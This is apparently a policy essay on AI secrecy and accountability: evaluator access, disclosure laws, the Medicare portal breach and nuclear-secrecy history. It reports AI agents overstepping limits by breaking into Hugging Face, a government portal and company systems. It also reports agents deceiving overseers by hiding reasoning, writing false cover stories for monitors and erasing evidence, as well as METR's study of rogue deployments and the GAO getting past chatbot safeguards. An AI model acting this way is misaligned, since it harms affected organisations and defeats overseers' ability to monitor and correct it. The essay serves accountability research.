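The table applies to models at or near the frontier. The case for secrecy is weaker for older models if anyone can already download an equally good model. The reasons are strongest for weights and safety methods, and mostly theoretical for unreleased capabilities.

| Information | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The few employees who need them | A thief gets a finished model and can remove its safeguards |
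| Algorithmic secrets | The developer's own researchers | Spreading them makes the race closer and leaves the leader less time for safety |
| Details of security measures | Cleared auditors and government security staff | Somebody has to check them, but the details help thieves |
| Detailed results on weapons or hacking | Government testers, and developers with similar models | They need the details to fix the problem, and so would an attacker |
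| Capabilities of unreleased models | Regulators, embedded evaluators and, under an agreement, the other parties | Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, while publicity could spur rivals on |
| Whether a developer has slowed down | Everyone, with the supporting evidence going to inspectors | Rivals are more likely to slow down if they can see that others have |
| Safety methods | Everyone, except for parts that mainly make models more capable | They make precautions cheaper for every developer |
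| Goals, governance and rules for release | Everyone | Rivals who expect to benefit from a developer's success have less reason to cut corners |

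## What is kept secret, and what does that do to accountability?

Regulators can hold a developer to account for an unreleased model only if they know roughly what it can do and how the developer is using it. Developers mostly decide what to tell regulators. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) claimed in April that AI companies were becoming less open as their models grew more powerful, and that the US federal government required no transparency from them. Since January 2026, however, California law has required large developers to send a state office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, though the public has no right to see the summaries.

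### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders often don't know which unreleased models exist and can't test the ones they hear about. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for the public because of its hacking ability, and gave it to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was marketing, or cover for a shortage of computing power, but most readers had no way to find out.

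Internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, is harder still to see. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI that developers often run their strongest models internally with key safeguards off, so published safety tests may not describe the model that staff use. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Developers have a decent reason to switch off refusals in such tests, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks, but that reason doesn't explain switching off the monitoring.

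Testers also hold back results. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got past the safeguards on each in under 12 hours and obtained information that could help with a bombing or an attack on the power grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The public report rightly leaves out the prompts. It also doesn't name the platforms in its detailed findings, so a legislator can't tell which company to question about which failure. But the GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms.

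Some incidents become public only through leaks. After Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked a German wiki, OpenAI confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than denying the employees' claim about executives. It also said that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

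Government contracts and classified evaluations are the most closely guarded information. Since 2024 the US nuclear weapons agency has tested whether Anthropic's models reveal nuclear secrets, and Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 that it doesn't publish the results. Even senior legislators have to ask for basic facts. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes a letter in which Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia requested a closed-door briefing on the President's use of chatbots, including the related vendor contracts and any past incidents.

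### When the strongest models stay inside

In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) argue that companies' internal and often private AI development threatens society. Charlotte Stix and her colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had made the argument at greater length earlier that year in the report *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

A company's best model is especially useful for building the next one, so the company has a reason to use it internally before selling it, or instead of selling it. As AI takes over more of the research, progress could speed up without any of the signs outsiders rely on, such as product launches and published tests.

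Apollo's researchers see two dangers in this. A model with goals its developers didn't intend might get access to the company's code, its computers and the training of its successors, with nobody outside watching. Or the company might keep control of its models and quietly gain more power than any government realised. They point out that in other dangerous industries the rules apply well before a product reaches a customer. A laboratory, for instance, needs permission to hold certain pathogens even if it never sells anything.

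The incidents of 2026 support the first worry, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. The second is still speculative. Companies need revenue to pay for their chips, and competition pushes them to release models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI released two new models for professional use on 17 November.

A week later, though, Mills reported for Axios that safety problems might keep some of the strongest models inside Anthropic and OpenAI (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). More than two dozen unnamed sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, they said, the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain. Some models hid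 their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company announced a general halt. OpenAI had itself released some details on 18 November. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), the company said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from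 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

Readers can't check most of what the employees said, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But the companies didn't dispute the central claim in their replies. If they did keep their best models in-house, as some of the sources suggest, Apollo's scenario would become normal practice. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. In a hearing, unlike a leak, a committee could ask an employee follow-up questions and then put the answers to the company.

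### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics agency. It then tried a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare health insurance. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way to run its own commands on the server. It read internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, and Australian ministers called the damage minor.

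The case is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events. The table applies Bovens's test of accountability (explanation, questioning, judgement and consequences) to each step. Dates up to the email are in Australian time.

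| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect on accountability |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | None, because neither OpenAI nor the government notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old test and training runs | Its internal review works, but it tells no outside forum |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | It gives notice 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after finding it |
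| 11–19 September | Services Australia reads the email and confirms the flaw, and news reaches the prime minister's office | A forum with real power learns of the breach nine days after the email |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | Outsiders can start asking questions |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary committee | Explanation and questioning mostly work |
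| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review but withholds the findings | The public learns the remedies but not the full judgement |
| By early December | No penalty or criminal investigation | Consequences are limited to embarrassment and promises |

No classification rule caused OpenAI's delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical contacts. Both explanations are believable, but they show why a company shouldn't decide alone when it understands enough to tell the victim. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister,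 had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The email was also easy to misread because it described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found. The minister responsible said officials didn't clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September (National Herald, *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*). Albanese made his announcement in New York the next day (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*).

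The government was also slow. Services Australia took a day and a half to open the email and several more days to confirm the flaw. It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. In the released messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. The ministers' first account was a little too reassuring. Marles said the agent's contact with other government sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but the documents describe the failed attempt on the health statistics agency.

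The October hearing worked better. Kwon apologised and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI would now notify victims before it had all the facts, and it had just reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. But Altman declined to appear, so the committee had to question Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

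Accountability was weakest when it came to consequences. Albanese had raised the possibility of criminal charges, but the federal police said they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the government does plan to create an AI safety regulator. The review recommended that officials consider compulsory incident reports with a deadline, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting this advice created no new duty. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, says the government withheld both the findings and the report. The report may describe weak points in government computers, which would justify cutting some passages but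 not withholding criticism of how officials handled the email.

### Deeks's double black box

In Australia, a company and a civilian agency eventually answered questions in public. Public answers are much less likely when an intelligence agency or an army is using the AI. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has worked as a lawyer for the US National Security Council, examines this problem in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*.

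Deeks describes two black boxes, one inside the other. The outer box is the secrecy around national security agencies. Democracies cope with this secrecy by letting a few people review the agencies' work on the public's behalf, including legislators on intelligence committees, judges, inspectors general and the agencies' own lawyers. The inner box is the AI system, whose reasoning even its operators may not be able to follow. Deeks worries that the people overseeing the agencies won't be able to follow it either.

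Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to suggest names for a terrorist watch list, and it wrongly suggests a chemistry student. Members of a legislative committee could ask about the model, but only if they knew it existed. They couldn't show the details to an outside expert without clearance, or tell voters what they had learned. If they belonged to the minority party, they usually couldn't force anyone to answer either. (Raskin and Garcia wrote their letter from that position. Their party gains subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.)

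The student could sue, but she might be unable to prove that the model contributed to her trouble at airports. The US government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. Even a judge who read the whole file in private might find a risk score but no reasons for it.

An inspector general might learn from the agency's records that analysts accepted 98% of the model's suggestions, but not whether the suggestions were right or whether the analysts checked them. The company that built the model may treat its training data as a trade secret, which would further hinder the inspector.

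The officials using the model have the same difficulty. The American watch list requires reasonable suspicion, and an analyst who sees only a score can't say what the suspicion is. Secrecy prolongs this ignorance because few people are in a position to notice it. In 2009 the National Security Agency admitted to the secret court supervising it that nobody at the agency had a complete technical understanding of its system for Americans' phone records, even though the system didn't use modern AI. The agency had been breaking the court's rules for years.

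Human judgement is often opaque too, and an analyst may not be able to explain a hunch. AI has an advantage here because a tester can run a model on thousands of old cases and count its mistakes, but only if the agency keeps the exact version it used and allows independent testing. An inspector cannot simply rely on the model's own record of its reasoning. Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to cover their tracks and alter those records. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the evidence "super, super unreliable". OpenAI's investigators faced these problems with their own company's agents, so an inspector with less access would probably do worse.

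### Where AI law stops

Two of the main international legal texts on AI, the EU AI Act (Article 2) and the Council of Europe convention (Article 3), exclude much of the use of AI for national security.

| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Excludes AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Lets states exclude activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests, if these comply with international law and respect democratic institutions |
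| Defence | Same exclusion | Excludes national defence completely |
| Work before release | Excludes research and testing before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions | Excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The word "exclusively" narrows the EU's exclusion. If a company sells the same AI system to banks and to an army, the Act still applies to the system, though not to the army's use of it. Police work is not excluded as such, so the Act begins to apply if a police force adopts a system built for soldiers. The exclusion also refers to AI "systems", which the Act distinguishes from general-purpose models, so lawyers could disagree about whether it covers a bare model supplied only to an army.

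In another respect the exclusion is broad, because it covers any type of organisation that does the work, including a private contractor. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments couldn't avoid EU privacy law by citing national security when they made telecoms companies hand over data. The AI Act's wording seems intended to prevent a similar ruling about AI contractors. The Act also doesn't require a government to get approval before relying on the exclusion, so a regulator might never learn that an excluded system existed.

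The convention's exclusion covers more activities, since an activity can be "related to" national security without having it as its only purpose. The convention attaches conditions to the exclusion, but a state that relies on it largely judges for itself whether it has met them, because the convention has no court of its own.

The exclusions for unreleased models may matter more to a frontier developer than those for armies. According to the AI Act's introductory text, the duties on general-purpose models shouldn't apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model only for AI research could therefore argue that these duties didn't apply to the model, even though this is the use that worries Apollo most.

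### What atomic secrecy protected, and what it prevented

*Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, describes an earlier US attempt to keep a powerful technology secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, any information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power was secret until the government decided it was safe to publish. This applied even to new findings that a physicist worked out at home.

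The secrets were real and included bomb designs, methods of producing uranium and plutonium, and the number of bombs. But spies such as Klaus Fuchs had already given the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets tested a close copy in August 1949. The 1946 law also shut out Britain, a wartime partner, which built its own bomb anyway and tested it in 1952.

Secrecy still left room for some public debate. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a general account of how it had made the bomb, and Americans then debated whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. They had much less chance to debate the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build it, and most of them warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. Officials considered this advice in secret,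 and President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work would go ahead. That spring the government made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue in which the physicist Hans Bethe argued against the weapon. Officials objected to technical details in the article, which the magazine's publisher said were already public.

Officials also kept information from each other. The number of bombs was so secret that many people planning for war didn't know how few there were. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the 1946 law, later questioned how Congress could make sensible decisions on defence without knowing the number.

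Some of the secrecy protected only the government. During and just after the war, doctors working with the bomb project injected patients with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. In 1947 an official ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". No full public account appeared until the 1990s.

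There is still a good case for much of what the government did. Nobody can take back a published bomb design, and in 1946 officials couldn't be sure which detail would save another country a year of work. The Soviet Union had excellent spies, but most countries didn't, so secrecy may have slowed other programmes even though it failed against the main rival. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Scarce materials, alliances and treaties probably explain more of that than secrecy does, but secrecy very likely contributed.

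That case covers designs and production methods, but not the decision to build a weapon a thousand times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. People could have debated that decision without knowing how to make the weapon. Oppenheimer's committee recognized this at the time and recommended declassifying enough about the hydrogen bomb for the government to make a public statement of policy.

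## Can developers be held to account when some facts must stay secret?

Under tiered disclosure, a developer can give the public a summary of a finding, regulators a fuller version, and a few reviewers with security clearances the details that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Oppenheimer's committee wanted something similar for the hydrogen bomb. The difficulty is making sure the public summary is faithful to evidence that most readers will never see.

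### One finding in three versions

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Twenty volunteers with no biology training, who can use only the internet, try to plan one stage of growing a dangerous virus, and three succeed. Another twenty can use both the internet and the model, and eleven succeed.

| Who is told | What they learn | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
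| The public | The model gave untrained people substantial help with dangerous biological work, what the company did about it, who checked the test, and what kind of detail is missing | Question the decision to continue |
| A regulator | Also the test's design and results, how often the safeguards fail, and which staff use the model without them | Demand more tests, or block the model if the law allows |
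| Cleared reviewers | Also the virus, the stage of the work, the prompts and the model's answers | Judge whether the test was realistic and whether the fix works |

A company could probably publish the success rates too, since they don't help anyone grow a virus. It might prefer to leave them out and write "some help", which would be true but misleading.

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders know about the difference only because Anthropic let METR compare the versions.

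Omissions are harder to catch than redactions, because a redaction at least shows readers where something is missing. METR (2026) read the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons given for them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February report had no specific redactions to assess but relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying material.

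### What the law requires

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier safety, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) noted in August. The table compares two of them, California's and New York's, with the EU's AI Act.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who is told | The public gets safety plans and reports on new models. A state emergency office gets incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The public gets safety plans and model reports. An office in the financial services department gets incident reports | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office |
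| What a company may withhold | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same from the public | Little from the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | No general duty, though a voluntary code of practice often expects outside evaluation |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
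| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The third state is Illinois. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes all three states' laws as mostly concerned with safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports.

California sensibly requires a company that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The company must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator can check it later.

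The company would report the virus finding to Californian officials in its regular summary of risks from internal use if it judged the risk catastrophic. The finding probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident, because nobody had been hurt. In the EU, the AI Office would normally learn of it around the time the model went on sale, and might never do so if the model stayed inside the company. But the EU could punish concealment much more severely. For a company with $40 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

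The main duties in the state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups doubt such exemptions spare them the burden of compliance. The exemptions could also let a small company with a dangerous model avoid most of the duties.

### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company left out of every version of its disclosures. California protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's act has no equivalent, so employees there depend on general labour law. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered the AI Act since August 2026, also protect contractors and sometimes people who go public,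 for instance when the danger is imminent.

None of these laws was written with outside evaluators in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC reporting carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Wiblin cites a Wall Street Journal report that the firings resulted from a leak investigation.

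Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to evaluators. This fear would do damage even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. A company that invites evaluators in could agree in writing that staff may answer their questions. The agreement could also require evaluators to protect what they hear.

### Access and money

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on facts that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use.

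In September Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access", and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Anthropic has since given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems access as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

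Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the first level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some details and they may publicly dispute the redactions. METR is at the third level, with deeper access and similar publication rights. SecureBio, the nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at the first level, so if Anthropic had a finding like the one about the virus, the specialists best placed to judge it would need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights after the current review.

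OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible partners but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture directly to provide embedded evaluators, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant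 business.

Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone needn't disqualify an evaluator. But financial auditors work to standards that their clients didn't write, and regulators can punish them for a bad audit. AI evaluators face no such penalty for failing the public, and a developer they annoy may not invite them back. A levy on all frontier developers, paid into a fund that assigns evaluators to companies, would weaken the incentive to please developers.

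### Who edits the findings?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch embedded evaluation teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

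Anthropic replied that Reuters' description wasn't accurate for all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports. It said it only redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made redactions. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks, and a week later it announced METR's terms.

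More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the evaluators' letter, which also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The rules were still changing in late October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing and asked for only minor changes.

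A company can influence a report without using a veto. When METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI redacted some non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing its comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also admitted that their judgement calls were shaped by a worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. A legal duty to admit investigators would remove most of that worry.

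A columnist in the Financial Express suggests letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide which dangerous details to withhold. The evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement would still go on record. This is better than letting the company or the evaluator decide, because the company has an interest in redacting too much and the evaluator may underestimate what a rival could learn.

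### What METR learned from the inside

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is a good test of what outside reviewers can find out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and see private information about how the companies used them. The report covers one month from 16 February. The main question was whether AI agents might start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

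METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going once the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes one in which an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software and then inserted code to erase the evidence.

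No test of a public model could have produced those findings, and comparing four companies made it hard to dismiss the problem as one developer's mistake. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public evidence could be published, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The redactions didn't ruin the exercise, since METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the public report noted otherwise.

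METR's review was limited mostly by time and evidence. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had foreseen the general danger, but its review covered only February and March and couldn't identify the test in which the attack would happen. Reviewers who depend on a company's records also learn only what the company has recorded and handed over. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after they had noticed gaps.

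METR's autumn work at Anthropic was more thorough, but METR told the public less about what it found. Its staff could share their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR published a table describing the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

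Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up the research would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The risk of helping others go faster is a good reason to keep algorithms secret. It would be a much weaker reason to hide whether a company had crossed its own threshold, and METR was able to publish its view on that.

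### Claims that nobody can yet verify

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) argues that much of the talk about auditing is premature because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. A financial auditor can check a company's cash because everybody agrees on what cash is, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may score well on behavioural tests because training taught it to pass them. Nobody can put a confident upper limit on the risk for even the next few months, since AI-automated research might suddenly produce much more capable systems.

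She wants developers to publish far more concrete evidence about the risk, what they are doing to manage it, and how well that works. Reports on alignment training and on monitoring should be detailed enough for a rival to copy a method and see whether it works on its own models. Developers rarely share such details privately, for legal and social reasons, so publication is the main way they learn from each other. Outside evaluators should investigate open questions as scientists would, and publish their evidence and methods along with their verdicts. Other scientists could then disagree with the verdicts, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that favours the developer.

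METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it is to hold developers to account when some facts stay secret. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the speed of AI research because they can't see most of the evidence behind it. Cotra accepts that secrets and limited staff time will prevent full openness, and METR itself left its prompts and code out of the Hugging Face report.

Her argument is right about claims such as "our model is safe", but auditors can still check much of what a developer does. They can find out whether a training run stopped on the promised date, whether monitoring was on, when staff found an incident and whom they told. Those checks would have been useful in 2026, when Anthropic's agents hacked three companies without the usual monitoring and OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. A developer could pass every check and still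 build something dangerous, so a clean audit shouldn't count as proof of safety.

The same gap appears in proposed laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law explains in detail how the law would override state rules. The blueprint is much less specific about measurement methods, risk thresholds and which institutions would carry out assessments.

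### The accord, the five principles and the draft bill

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four safety measures is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it doesn't set out how the reviews should work. In Bovens's terms, the executives accepted an obligation without a forum that could judge whether they had met it. The accord may still have made it more awkward for them to refuse evaluators.

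Amodei's November essay proposed legislation to cover how developers assess risk, who tests and audits their models, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and the overall pace of progress.

The first amounts to tiered disclosure. Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, disclose serious incidents publicly, and share the most sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. Under the second, government agencies or testers they license would examine models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. The fourth might include a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model could help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams'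 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The fifth would make developers meet safety thresholds before going further.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that anyone could stop a determined company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and keeps its own separate policy.

Six weeks before the essay appeared, Politico revealed a draft federal bill that Anthropic was showing to congressional offices. The draft would require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would assess developers. Developers could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes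 would have 72 hours to tell the department.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft bill would let the department halt a model only if it convinced a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also override state rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reports.

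Amodei's essay is hard to reconcile with that last provision. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Under the draft, California couldn't shorten its 15-day reporting deadline after an incident like the Medicare breach. Anthropic had also written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, so whether the draft fits Anthropic's position largely depends on whether it counts as strong.

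Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the critics in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said Congress should override state law only narrowly and in return for a very strong federal standard. He said common federal rules made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents, and that some members of Congress wouldn't back a bill that left the states unconstrained. He added that Anthropic would revise the bill's wording to make clear that states still have a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

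His answer is consistent with Amodei's essay only if disclosure is one of the exceptions to "most areas". That would be an odd exception, because a state that wants to protect its residents needs to know what a developer has found. Uniform forms and deadlines would save companies work, but a federal minimum could save them most of that work and still let states ask for more.

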